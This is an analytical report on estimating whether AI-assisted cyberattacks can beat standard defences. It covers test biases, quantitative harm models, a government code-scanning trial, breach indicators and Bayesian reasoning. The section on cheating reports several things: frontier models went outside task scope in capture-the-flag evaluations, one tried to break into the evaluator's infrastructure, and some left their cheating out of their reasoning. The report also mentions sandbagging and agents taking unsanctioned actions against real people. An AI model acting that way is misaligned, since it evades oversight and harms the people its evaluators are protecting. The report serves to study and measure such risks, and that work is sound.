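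The most serious gap is the attacks that nobody has noticed. Suppose (again with invented figures) that AI-assisted attackers break into 110 organisations, 100 through a missing control and 10 by beating working ones. Attackers who can beat working controls are probably also better at staying hidden, so suppose investigators learn of 80 of the first group but only two of the second. Only about 2% of the recorded break-ins would then involve beating working controls, when the real share is about 9%.

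The NCSC's finding that attacks using these frameworks are easy to detect has the same problem, because the agency hears mostly about attacks that someone detected.

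## From a laboratory result to an estimate of real threat

Evaluators can record everything a model does in a test, so their evidence doesn't depend on a victim noticing an attack. But test conditions are artificial and can make a model look more or less dangerous than it would be in use. Even an accurate measure of a model's ability isn't enough to estimate the threat, which also depends on who wants to attack and what stops them.

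### How a test can overstate danger

Test targets are usually simpler than real ones. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, point out that most evaluations test isolated skills, and that results from tests where the model can read the source code don't reliably carry over to targets where it can't. Results also depend on the test's difficulty. One AI system finished in the top 3% of picoCTF, a high-school-level hacking competition, but solved nothing in PlaidCTF, a professional one. A model may also have seen the test's answers in training, as OpenAI suspected when Astra got full marks on old browser flaws.

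Most tests also give the model a clear goal and guarantee that it can be reached. Zero Energy was unusual in having no planted route. As an invented example, suppose a model finds the flaw in half of the test programs that contain one. If only one real program in ten has a flaw that an attacker could use, the model would find a way into about 5% of real programs and spend most of its effort on programs with no such flaw.

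Tests usually don't penalise a model for setting off alarms, so it is free to try every approach it can generate. AISI's early ranges were scored this way.

### Cheating on the task

A model can also score well without doing the task. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, examines capture-the-flag tasks whose rules limit what the model may attack. AISI counts a model as cheating when it goes outside those limits to reach the goal by a shortcut. An AI monitor read the record of each run. It can miss cases, so the cheating figures are minimums.

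All five models tried to cheat without being prompted. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 tried in 14.1% of its runs (67 of 475), GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% and GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, compared with 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Mythos Preview. More capable models didn't cheat more often, and AISI thinks developers' training methods explain much of the difference.

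Some kinds of cheating are stronger evidence of danger than others. A model that breaks into the testing system has shown that it can hack, unlike one that finds the solution on the internet. A criminal would welcome that hacking skill, since real attacks have no rules about scope. AISI set up one task wrongly, leaving it with no solution, so the model's run would be scored as a plain failure. But during that run, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own infrastructure, and AISI says this could have worked if the infrastructure had been less secure.

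As a rough estimate, the cheating the monitor detected could have inflated Sol's success rate by up to 12.6 percentage points. This assumes that every detected attempt earned credit and that Sol could not have solved any of those tasks honestly. Undetected cheating could add to the figure. AISI reads the transcripts behind its published capability results and knows of no model that cheated successfully in them. This is good reason to trust those results, though reviewers may have missed some cheating. By contrast, AISI says cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of Sol.

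To detect cheating, evaluators have to check what the models did, which slows down their results. Asking the models is unreliable because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Reading their reasoning is also unreliable, because Opus 4.7 wrote none in 87% of its cheating cases and Sol's showed no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of its own.

### How a test can understate danger

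A model may score low because of the tools and instructions around it, known as its scaffold. Bengio and colleagues report that outside researchers with better scaffolds have found more hacking ability in some models than pre-release tests did. Too small a computing budget also lowers scores. Some models have also done worse in evaluations than they could, which researchers call sandbagging.

Most tests also leave out human help. Suppose an attack has ten stages, and a model succeeds 90% of the time at nine of them but always fails at the tenth. Alone, the model scores zero on a test that counts only complete attacks. If a person can reliably do the tenth stage, the two together succeed 0.9^9, or about 39%, of the time. Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that attackers still typically worked with models in this way, giving direction and stepping in when the model made a mistake.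 Agents have since become much better at working alone, but an attacker can still help them.

The size of these errors depends on the attacker and the target, so they don't simply cancel out. Leaving defenders out of a test matters a great deal if the real target is a bank with a good monitoring team, but hardly at all if it is a clinic where nobody reads the alerts. Leaving out human help matters most when the attacker is skilled. The same score could therefore exaggerate what a novice could do to the bank and understate what an experienced group could do to the clinic.

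### What an attack needs besides ability

An attack usually starts with someone who has a motive. The attacker needs access to a capable model without working safeguards, as well as infrastructure, such as servers that investigators can't easily trace. A criminal also needs a way to turn the break-in into money. Any attacker must accept the risk of arrest or, for a state, of retaliation.

AI can affect some of these conditions indirectly by making attacks cheaper. Suppose a small firm would pay a $5,000 ransom and an attack on it has a 4% chance of success (both figures are invented). The expected return is $200, so the attack isn't worth attempting if it takes $1,000 of skilled labour. If it takes $50 in model fees instead, the expected return is four times the cost, and the firm becomes a target even though its defences haven't weakened.

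Other conditions respond much less. A cheaper attack doesn't make a government more willing to risk a war. More break-ins may not bring a ransomware gang more money either, if it is already too busy to negotiate with all its victims.

An attack can happen without anyone having a motive. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), some safety filters were off when agents in its July test acted against real people. The technical paper, quoted in Willison's *Incident Report* (2026), reports 19 instances of unsanctioned action in 122 attempts at two challenges. None succeeded, and AISI knows of no harm. For accidents like this, the agents' behaviour and the limits on their access matter more than criminal incentives.

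### Nine attack scenarios

In December 2025 a team led by SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, published *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). The paper models nine attack scenarios, each combining an attacker from RAND's classes with a type of target and a method. The last column of the table shows how the best AI of autumn 2025 changed the expected yearly harm in each model, assuming attackers had unrestricted access to it.

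| Scenario | Attacker | Target | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and invoice fraud | OC1 | Small and mid-sized firms, regional banks | Up (largest rise) |
| Data theft with bought passwords, then extortion | OC2 | Small and mid-sized organisations with valuable data | Up |
| Stealing login details to sell | OC2 | Small and mid-sized firms | Up |
| Overloading an online service with traffic | OC3 | Banks, shops, telecoms and internet companies | Up |
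| Ransomware, small firm | OC3 | 75–250 employees | Up |
| Ransomware, large firm | OC3 | Hundreds to a few thousand employees | Down |
| Sabotage of a smaller electricity network | OC4 | Regional utility | Up |
| Sabotage of a larger electricity network | OC4 | Utility serving several states | Up |
| Espionage | OC5 | Large defence contractor | Down |

The ransomware and sabotage scenarios are paired to test whether AI lets attackers move on to bigger and better-defended victims, which is close to testing whether it defeats standard defences. There was no clear sign of this for ransomware. In the models, successful attacks rose sharply against small firms but only modestly against large ones. Results for electricity networks were mixed. These findings fit the NCSC's expectation of a widening divide between well-defended organisations and the rest, but the support is weak because no human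 expert made the original estimates of AI's effect on the larger targets.

### From a benchmark score to yearly harm

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, explain the method. Expected yearly harm is a product of four factors:

harm per year = *N* × *f* × *P* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of attackers, *f* is how many attacks each one attempts in a year, *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *D* is the damage from a successful attack. Separating *N* from *f* makes it possible to tell whether AI brings in new attackers or makes existing ones busier.

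To estimate *P*, the team divides the attack into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' behaviour into 14 tactics, such as getting in, gaining higher privileges and moving between machines. A model includes only the stages where failure would end the attack. The chance of success is then

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ,

where each *p* is the chance of completing a stage, given that the attacker completed the one before. If an attacker can try two independent methods at a stage and needs only one to work, the chance for that stage is *a* + *b* − *ab*, where *a* and *b* are the chances for each method.

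The team first used past incidents and statistics to estimate what each factor would be if AI gave attackers no real help, and had a specialist review each scenario. To test whether the reviews worked, they secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three.

The team then linked the factors to two benchmarks. Cybench consists of 40 hacking-competition tasks, and BountyBench uses real vulnerabilities for which companies had paid rewards. For each factor, the team chose about five tasks of increasing difficulty from one of the benchmarks. It asked experts what the factor would be if a given task were the hardest that the attacker's AI could solve more than nine times in ten. The experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range.

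The experts' answers connect a test score to each part of the formula. If a new model can solve a harder task, the team can look up the corresponding values and recalculate the harm. A computer repeats the calculation many times with values drawn at random from the experts' ranges, which gives a spread of possible results instead of a single figure.

### A worked example

The table applies the formula to ransomware attacks on small firms. Every number in it is invented.

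| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups (*N*) | 100 | 150 | 1.5 |
| Attempts per group per year (*f*) | 20 | 30 | 1.5 |
| Chance of getting in | 30% | 40% | 1.33 |
| Chance of gaining higher privileges | 50% | 60% | 1.2 |
| Chance of moving between machines | 50% | 60% | 1.2 |
| Chance of encrypting the data | 80% | 80% | 1 |
| Damage per success (*D*) | $1 million | $1.1 million | 1.1 |

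Without AI, the four stages give *P* = 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 6%. The groups make 2,000 attempts, succeed 120 times and cause $120 million of damage. With AI, *P* is about 11.5%. The groups make 4,500 attempts, succeed about 518 times and cause about $570 million of damage.

Harm is almost five times as high, although the number of attempts is the only factor that has at least doubled. On the logarithmic scale the team uses, more than half of the increase comes from the larger number of attempts, and most of the rest comes from a higher success rate. The firms' defences still stop almost nine attacks in ten, so someone who looked only at the losses might wrongly conclude that the defences had collapsed.

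The formula also shows how much a single control could reduce harm. If firms improved their network separation enough to halve the attackers' chance of moving between machines, from 60% to 30%, total harm with AI would also halve, to about $285 million. If safeguards on the AI models kept most groups from getting unrestricted access, so that only a quarter of the extra $450 million of harm remained, the total would be about $233 million.

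### Human and simulated experts

Human experts estimated AI's effect in only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against small firms. The team approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. They made their estimates separately, discussed them in a workshop and then revised them. This scenario required 50 estimates from each expert in each round, so repeating the process for all nine scenarios would have been slow and expensive.

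For the other eight, the team simulated experts by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 five descriptions of a cybersecurity specialist and having it answer as each one. One human expert then checked all the simulated estimates for implausible values.

Human and simulated experts both estimated the ransomware scenario for small firms. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so if *N*, *f* and *D* are each half as large, their product is an eighth as large. In some cases, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total harm were more than ten times the simulated ones.

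Nobody knows whether the human or the simulated estimates were closer to the truth. Murray and colleagues think the simulated estimates may be too low in general, which would also affect the other eight scenarios. But the humans disagreed widely with each other, especially about quantities and very capable AI. One person's figure for AI-assisted attacks was a third of their figure for attacks without AI, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

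The two scenarios in which AI appeared to reduce harm show another problem. The simulated experts argued that the AI of 2025 could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down, which is possible. But part of the fall seems to be a side effect of the calculation. For quantities, the method uses a curve whose average is

(*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6,

where *a* and *b* are its lowest and highest values and *m* is the most likely one. With invented values of 5, 10 and 75, the average is 20. If a simulated expert keeps the most likely value at 10 but lowers the highest to 21, the average falls to 11. The estimate has almost halved, although the expert still thinks the same value most likely. The simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the original estimates had, so the apparent benefit of AI in these scenarios shouldn't reassure anyone.

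### What the models leave out

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions and consider comparisons between scenarios or stages more useful. They publish the numbers so that critics can identify which estimate they dispute. This is an advantage over a threshold that depends on a word like "severe", because two people who disagree about the total can trace the disagreement to a particular factor.

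The models account for ordinary defences in the chance of success at each stage, but not for how defenders respond to AI. They also leave out safeguards, because the team assumed that determined attackers could get around them. The team says that a factor for access will matter more as safeguards improve. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, although the scenario with the largest rise depends on it. The nine scenarios don't add up to the world's total cyber risk, because each one is narrow and many kinds of attack are missing.

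A critic who commented on the team's post *Quantitative AI risk assessment* thought that multiplying the factors might mislead. If attacks become very profitable, many more people will attempt them, and if losses grow, victims will spend more on defence. The models miss both effects because they treat the factors as independent. Suppose two futures are equally likely, one with 100 attackers who succeed 5% of the time and one with 300 who succeed 15% of the time, and each attacker makes one attempt. Multiplying the average number of attackers (200) by the average success rate (10%) gives 20 successes. The true average is 25, because more people attack when attacks work better.

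The critic would ask experts directly for the total harm and let them account for such effects. The team replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that people asked for a total may be imagining different attacks. Narrow questions are better for showing which stage matters, but agreement on every stage helps little if the formula that combines the stage estimates is wrong. The team hopes to use both methods and check one against the other.

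It also conceded that relying on two benchmarks was probably the main limitation, and work is under way to add cyber ranges and records of real incidents. These additions are needed more now than in 2025, when the best models solved about 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench, and an AI that could reliably solve every task was hypothetical. Models that can break into a hardened network are probably near or beyond the top of the benchmarks' scale, where the method can no longer tell them apart.

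### A trial on real government code

In June 2026 the Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* described a test on real systems. The centre is a partnership between the NCSC and Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. For a month, teams from nine government organisations met weekly and used frontier models to search the government's published code for unknown flaws, with help from specialists at AISI and the NCSC.

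Finding 407 weaknesses cost £13,000 in model fees, or about £32 each. The most serious could have let an outsider bypass a login, expose data or run code. One affected the automated tools behind an important digital service and could have led to the theft of secret keys. Departments fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

Some of the weaknesses were already known, and other controls reduced the danger they posed. One agent downgraded its own finding after establishing that a backup mechanism was in place. The importance of a flaw depends on the system around it, which a benchmark that gives a point for each flaw would not measure. People still had to check the agents' possible findings, and the agents generated them far faster than anyone could review them.

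The most successful teams gave models narrow tasks within a structured process. One team used six agents in sequence, each challenging the previous one's conclusions. Another ran ordinary scanning tools first, then had models investigate the results. The centre concluded that this structure mattered more than which leading model a team used. This supports the concern that testing a model with poor tools can badly understate its abilities. It also suggests that an attacker with a slightly older model and a good process may be nearly as capable as one with the latest model.

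The trial is better evidence that the models are useful than of how often they succeed. The centre doesn't say how many flaws the models missed or how many false alarms they raised, and it had no comparison group to show what the same staff would have found in a month without the models. The £13,000 also excludes the staff's time.

The code was public, so attackers could have searched it too. The model fees came to about £1,400 per organisation, well within an OC2 group's budget. Yet the centre found no sign that anyone had used the flaws. Perhaps no attacker had looked for them, perhaps none had access to a good enough model, or perhaps someone had got in without leaving a trace. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations, so it shows that the flaws could be found but not how likely an attack was.

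In July, AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* described a two-week search of the institute's own cloud systems for configuration mistakes rather than flaws in code. The government plans a second phase of its trial that will include unpublished code, where defenders should have a clearer advantage.

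## Which evidence would settle the question

Evidence can settle the question only if the two main views predict different results. One view is that AI will soon defeat standard defences, and the other is that well-run organisations will hold out because they have other controls behind their code. The trial on government code found hundreds of flaws, but this fits both views, since both predict that AI will find flaws cheaply.

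### How far one result should move an estimate

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. It is simplest in odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if the claim is true) / (chance of the result if it is false).

The claim is that attackers with OC2 resources ($10,000 and a few weeks), using AI, succeed in more than one in twenty attempts against organisations whose standard controls work and whose staff are watching for attacks. Suppose someone gives this claim a 20% chance, which is odds of 0.25 (the probabilities in this example are invented). A result that is five times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false raises the odds to 1.25, or about 56%. Even an alarming result leaves the estimate at 20% if it is equally likely in both cases.

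Much of the news about AI attacks does little to settle the question, because both views predict that agents will break into unpatched servers and, since Zero Energy, that new models will beat networks nobody is watching. A break-in at a company that had staff on watch and had passed a technical audit a month earlier would be much more informative.

A second independent result of the same strength would raise the estimate from 56% to 86%, but two agencies' reports on the same attacks would count as only one result.

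The number of attempts behind a reported success also matters. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success if the claim is true and a 3% chance if it is false. A success on a single attempt is then 3.3 times as likely if the claim is true, which raises the estimated probability of the claim from 20% to 45%. If a security company attacks twenty firms and announces only that it got into at least one, that result is just 1.9 times as likely if the claim is true, and the estimate rises from 20% to about 32%.

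### A decisive test

One of Meta's risk thresholds is close to the event that would settle the question. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the automated, end-to-end compromise of a company-sized network that is fully patched and protected by multi-factor login. The attack must also be quick, or much cheaper than buying the same service on the black market. However, the ability Meta links to this outcome is reliable success on professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, and a model could have that ability and still fail against a network with a good monitoring team.

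In a better test, an AI agent would attack the networks themselves. Evaluators could commission twenty networks from different designers, each built to published guidance such as the Cyber Assessment Framework. The networks would differ in size, software and use of cloud services. The agent would start on the internet with no login details and could spend up to $10,000 on each network over several weeks.

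Monitoring staff watch every network for three months without knowing when the attack will come. Simulated employees keep working on the networks, so a defender who blocks all traffic visibly disrupts their work. Evaluators should also include a few extra networks without attacking them, to measure how often staff shut down systems over a false alarm.

Human attack teams get the same budget as the AI agent and fresh copies of the same networks. If they succeed as often as the agent, the networks may be weak, and the test has shown little about what AI adds.

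| Feature of the test | What it guards against | Closest test so far |
|---|---|---|
| Networks from many designers | One weakness explaining every success | AISI's Zero Energy, a single hardened network |
| Start from outside | Skipping the outer defences | AISI intended this, but a router fault gave the models a shortcut |
| Staff who don't know the date | Mistaking an unwatched network for a defended one | Studies with AI defenders, who had time to prepare |
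| Human attack teams | Crediting AI with success against weak networks | AISI compared models only with one another |
| Criteria published beforehand | Reinterpreting the result afterwards | AISI described its expectations after the test |

AISI plans to give models a proper start from outside the network in its next range. It also expects to test leading models from other companies, which would show whether the result is specific to OpenAI's models (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

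Before the test, the evaluators should publish how they will interpret each possible score. With one attack on each of twenty networks, four or more successes could count as confirmation, while one to three would be inconclusive. Four or more successes would occur less than 2% of the time if the true success rate were 5%, and 89% of the time if it were 30%.

Refuting the claim takes a larger test than confirming it. If all twenty attacks failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence), well above the one-in-twenty threshold. The test would need 59 networks, with no successful attacks, to bring that upper limit below 5%, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. These calculations assume that the networks are a fair sample of well-run organisations, which the test's designers would have to justify.

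### Cost, law and safety

Even if the agent spent the full $10,000 on each of the twenty networks, the models would cost only $200,000. Building and monitoring the networks would cost more. Zero Energy took five months to build, so at that pace a team like AISI's would need 100 months to build twenty. Reusing parts would be faster but would make the networks more alike. Keeping one person on watch around the clock takes more than four full-time staff, although one team could watch several networks, as commercial monitoring firms do.

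Evaluators could avoid much of the building work by testing real organisations that agree to it. Companies already hire "red teams" to attack them and report what worked. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) says that the red teams at Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, now use AI-driven techniques. If several such firms published how often their attacks succeeded and failed, along with each client's security controls, they would provide some of the missing evidence fairly soon. Their clients aren't a random sample, since a company that pays for a red team probably takes security more seriously than most.

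The law limits tests on real networks. Breaking into a computer without authorisation is a crime in Britain, the United States and many other countries, and a company can't give permission on behalf of its suppliers or cloud providers. An agent might also go beyond the agreed targets, as happened in AISI's July test. Simulated networks with no route to the internet avoid these problems but are less realistic.

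### What breach reports can measure

Field data avoid the artificial conditions of a test, but they arrive late. The latest edition of Verizon's annual Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR), announced in May in *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), uses data from 2025, before the newest frontier models. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers attacks that Mandiant investigated in 2025, and *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counts the zero-days that attackers used that year.

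The values below are therefore mostly a baseline for judging later changes. If the publishers keep to their usual reporting periods, the 2027 editions will be the first to include the attacks of autumn 2026.

| Indicator | Latest value | Data source | Main confounder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of breaches at organisations with sound controls | Proxy: organisations fully fixed 26% of flaws known to be under attack | Verizon for the proxy; security audits for a direct measure | The share rises when more organisations adopt controls |
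| Time from patch to exploitation | Mean of −7 days | Mandiant | A few old zero-days can dominate the mean |
| Zero-days used by criminals | 9 | Google | Investigators can't link most zero-days to anyone |
| Time intruders go unnoticed | Median of 14 days | Mandiant | The mix of spies and criminals changes |
| Insurance claims by level of control | Held by individual insurers | Claims matched to security checks | Insurers choose their customers |

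The share of breaches that hit organisations with sound controls comes closest to testing the claim, but it is misleading because it also rises as more organisations adopt those controls. Suppose (with invented figures) that 30% of organisations have sound controls and suffer 5% of all breaches, so their risk is about an eighth of everyone else's. If adoption then rises to 60% and the controls work as well as before, the share rises to about 16%. Someone who watched only the share would think the controls were failing. A better measure is the breach rate among organisations with sound controls, compared with the rate among the rest.

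Auditors also have to judge the controls before a breach, because investigators can nearly always find some lapse afterwards. If every lapse counts as a missing control, no breach can show that a working control failed. A company that passes its own audit may also lose its data through a supplier that would have failed one. Verizon found a third party involved in 48% of breaches.

The available proxies mostly measure how often controls are missing. Hive Security (2026), using Verizon's data, reports that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38% the year before. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons* finds that intruders still mainly get into cloud systems through stolen login details and configuration mistakes. These figures show that attackers have plenty of easy targets, but not how attackers would fare against organisations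 that fixed everything.

**Time to exploitation.** Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that exploitation came an average of 63 days after the patch in 2018, but seven days before it by 2025. That average can't establish that patching has become useless. If attackers exploit nine flaws ten days after the patch and one flaw 160 days before it, the mean is also seven days before the patch, but prompt patching would still have stopped nine of the ten.

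The median time to exploit would be more informative, especially if analysts separated zero-days from flaws with an available patch. If the median for flaws with a patch fell from days to hours, that would be direct evidence that normal patching schedules were too slow. The decline since 2018 began well before AI agents could write exploits, so AI can't explain all of it.

**Zero-days used by criminals.** AI should help groups obtain zero-days that they could not previously find or buy. According to SecurityBrief Asia, Google linked nine zero-days to financially motivated groups in 2025, five in 2024 and ten in 2023. Two of the nine led to ransomware. Charrier and colleagues' totals for all attackers were 90 in 2025, 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023, so neither series shows a jump by the end of 2025.

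If the number of zero-days linked to criminals varied only by chance around its average of eight a year, it would reach fifteen or more in less than 2% of years, so a count that high could indicate a real jump. But SecurityWeek notes that Google linked only 42 of the 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 to any attacker. If Google had identified the attackers behind the rest, and criminals were responsible for the same share of them, the count would have been about 19 without any change in criminal activity. Later discoveries also change the totals. VPN Central's *Google tracked 90 exploited zero-days in 2025, with enterprise targets rising fast* reports that Google first put the 2024 total at 75 and later revised it to 78.

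The median time intruders went unnoticed rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025. Mandiant attributes the increase largely to espionage and to North Koreans who take IT jobs under false identities. Both types of case had a median of 122 days, so having more of them can raise the overall median even if defenders detect each type of intrusion as quickly as before.

Either a rise or a fall in the time to detection could be bad news. A stealthy agent would lengthen it, but a fast ransomware agent would shorten it, because the victim learns of the attack from the ransom note. In 44% of Mandiant's ransomware cases, the victim first heard of the attack from the attacker. The share of intrusions that defenders stop before the attacker reaches the goal would be a much better indicator. Mandiant's closest figure is the share of cases in which organisations found the first evidence themselves, which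 rose from 43% to 52%, but some of them found it after the damage was done.

Changes in attackers' speed can also mislead, because attackers can get faster for reasons other than AI automation. The median time for one criminal group to hand its access to another fell from over eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Mandiant attributes the drop to closer cooperation, with the first group installing the second group's tools during the original break-in.

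**Insurance claims.** Breach reports cover only victims, but insurers also know which customers had no breach, so they can calculate the risk at each level of protection. Suppose that well-protected firms now make one claim per hundred policies each year, and poorly protected firms make four. If AI doubles the number of attacks but the controls still work, those figures become two and eight. If AI gets past the controls, they might become six and eight. Claims rise in both cases, but poorly protected firms claim four times as often as well-protected ones in the first case and only a third more often in the second.

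The comparison works only if insurers verify the controls, since firms may overstate them on an application form. Insurers may also refuse the worst-protected firms, which makes the remaining ones look more alike. Insurers would also need to leave fraud that involves no break-in out of the comparison.

### Wording a question that resolves cleanly

Forecasters can put a probability on an indicator only if everyone will later agree on what happened. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) is a useful model. It is the question behind the 4% forecast in the earlier comparison, and it drew 327 forecasts from 67 people. It specified which 19 countries and what kinds of infrastructure counted, and which sources could attribute an attack to a state. It gave examples of sufficient disruption, such as a two-hour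 outage or a loss of more than $1 million, and excluded pure espionage and attacks that defenders blocked.

The AI condition was much looser. AI-written phishing messages could qualify, and credible reporting that called an attack "AI-assisted" was enough, so a journalist's wording could have decided whether the question resolved "Yes". Another rule excluded disruption caused "solely" by defensive measures, which could have caused disputes because victims often shut down their own systems during an attack. Even an undisputed "Yes" would not have shown whether the attack had defeated standard defences, because the criteria didn't cover the victim's controls.

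A question about standard defences could read:

> Before 1 January 2028, will the NCSC, CISA or the FBI publish details of at least five intrusions that each meet three conditions? An AI agent must have gained administrator control without a person directing each step. The victim must have passed an independent technical audit against a government standard within the previous year. Investigators must have confirmed that the audited controls on the attacker's route were working.

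This wording specifies the deadline, the sources, the number of cases and the condition of the defences. But agencies rarely publish such details, so the question might resolve "No" even if AI were defeating good defences every week. Forecasters should therefore also be asked whether any of the three agencies will publish victims' audit results at all, because if none does, a "No" on the first question is almost no evidence that good defences are holding.

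A conditional question avoids some of this difficulty. Forecasters could estimate how many of the twenty networks an agent would break into if an institute ran the test before 2028, and the organisers would cancel the question if nobody ran it. The forecasts would then be about how strong the defences are rather than whether the test gets funded.

### Combining the indicators

No single field indicator is decisive, and several share causes, so it would be a mistake to multiply them together as independent evidence. Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, propose combining them in a Bayesian network. This is a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity, such as the skill of AI models or the speed of patching. Arrows show which quantities influence which, and each node has a table of probabilities that depend on the values of the nodes pointing to it. When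 analysts enter a new observation, a program uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities across the network.

One of Verizon's findings shows why the diagram matters. Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR* reports that 31% of breaches started with exploited flaws, up from 20% a year earlier. AI could explain the rise, but CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* reports that the researchers attribute more of it to organisations falling behind on patches. CIS's *Security Stagflation* cites supporting figures showing that the median organisation faced about 50% more critical flaws than the year before, and that the time to fix flaws fully rose from 32 days to 43.

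A small network can represent both explanations. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI has greatly improved attackers' ability to use flaws, and a 50% chance that patching has slowed. The chance of a sharp rise in exploitation is:

| | Patching has slowed | Patching has not slowed |
|---|---|---|
| AI has greatly helped attackers | 80% | 60% |
| AI has not | 60% | 10% |

These numbers are invented too. Seeing the rise raises the probability of the AI explanation from 20% to 33%. Learning that patching has slowed then lowers it to 25%, because the slowdown accounts for much of the rise. If patching had not slowed, the probability would go up to 60%. The same headline figure can therefore be weak or strong evidence, depending on a second measurement, in this case the speed of patching.

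Where data are scarce, Jackson and colleagues would start from experts' estimates and express each expert's confidence as a number of imaginary past cases. For example, an expert who estimates a 10% success rate, weighted as twenty cases, contributes two successes in twenty attempts. If a test then produces three successes in ten attempts, the combined estimate is five in thirty, or about 17%. As real cases accumulate, they would gradually outweigh the expert's estimate.

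The network's final node could be the risk threshold, with states from "Low" to "Intolerable". A developer might commit to restricting a model once the probability of "Intolerable" passed a stated figure. Most companies' thresholds include no probabilities, though some have tried other numbers. Magic, an AI developer, set one threshold at a tenfold cut in the cost of finding zero-days or breaking into critical infrastructure. OpenAI once proposed a threshold of doubled productivity on important hacking tasks, but later dropped it.

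Analysts can also use the network to find which measurement would change the answer most, and so which study to fund first. To check the network, they can give it only data from before a known incident, such as the 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude, and see whether it assigns that incident a reasonable probability.

The method has serious limits. Nodes that allow only success or failure leave out partial successes, and someone has to keep revising the structure as attacks change. Biased industry reports could lead to a precise but wrong result. Jackson and colleagues also accept that no calculation can determine how much risk is intolerable, which is a decision for society. A Bayesian network seems most useful here for showing where people disagree, and much less useful for producing a single number everyone should trust.

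### What would count for and against imminent danger

No evidence can count against the claim that this is "imminent" unless the word is given a date. If it means within a year, the following results would be informative. The cut-offs are proposals, and agreeing on them before the data arrive matters most.

| Evidence | For imminent danger | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| The twenty-network test | Four or more successes, and clearly more than the human teams | No successes; 59 networks without one would be much stronger |
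| Intrusions at audited, watched organisations | More than one in twenty reaches its goal | Fewer than one in twenty does, with investigators also searching for attacks nobody noticed |
| Insurance claims | Well-protected firms' risk approaches that of poorly protected firms | The difference holds while total claims rise |
| Zero-days used by criminals in a year | Fifteen or more, with investigators identifying the attacker about as often as in 2025 | Ten or fewer, after a full year of capable open-weight models |
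| Tests of evasion | Large gains from one model to the next | Little change over several generations of models |

Some existing evidence belongs in the right-hand column, such as GPT-6 Astra's lack of progress in Irregular's evasion tests. But those tests cover only one step between models and don't include the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. Devdiscourse's *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents, Verizon report says* reports that Verizon's researchers concluded AI was mainly scaling up techniques that defenders already knew how to detect, though they warned that this might already be out of date.

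Martin reported in September that attacks had not risen. This was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the number of attacks depends on tools and motives as well as on whether defences work.

A lack of reported cases would lower the probability of imminent danger only slowly. Suppose the chance of a well-documented defeat of good defences in each quarter is 15% if danger is imminent and 2% otherwise. Starting from a 20% probability of imminent danger, one such case would raise it to about 65%, while a whole year without one would lower it only to about 12%. The twenty-network test would be faster. If the success rate in that test were 10% under imminent danger and 2% otherwise, twenty failures would lower the probability from 20% to about 4%.
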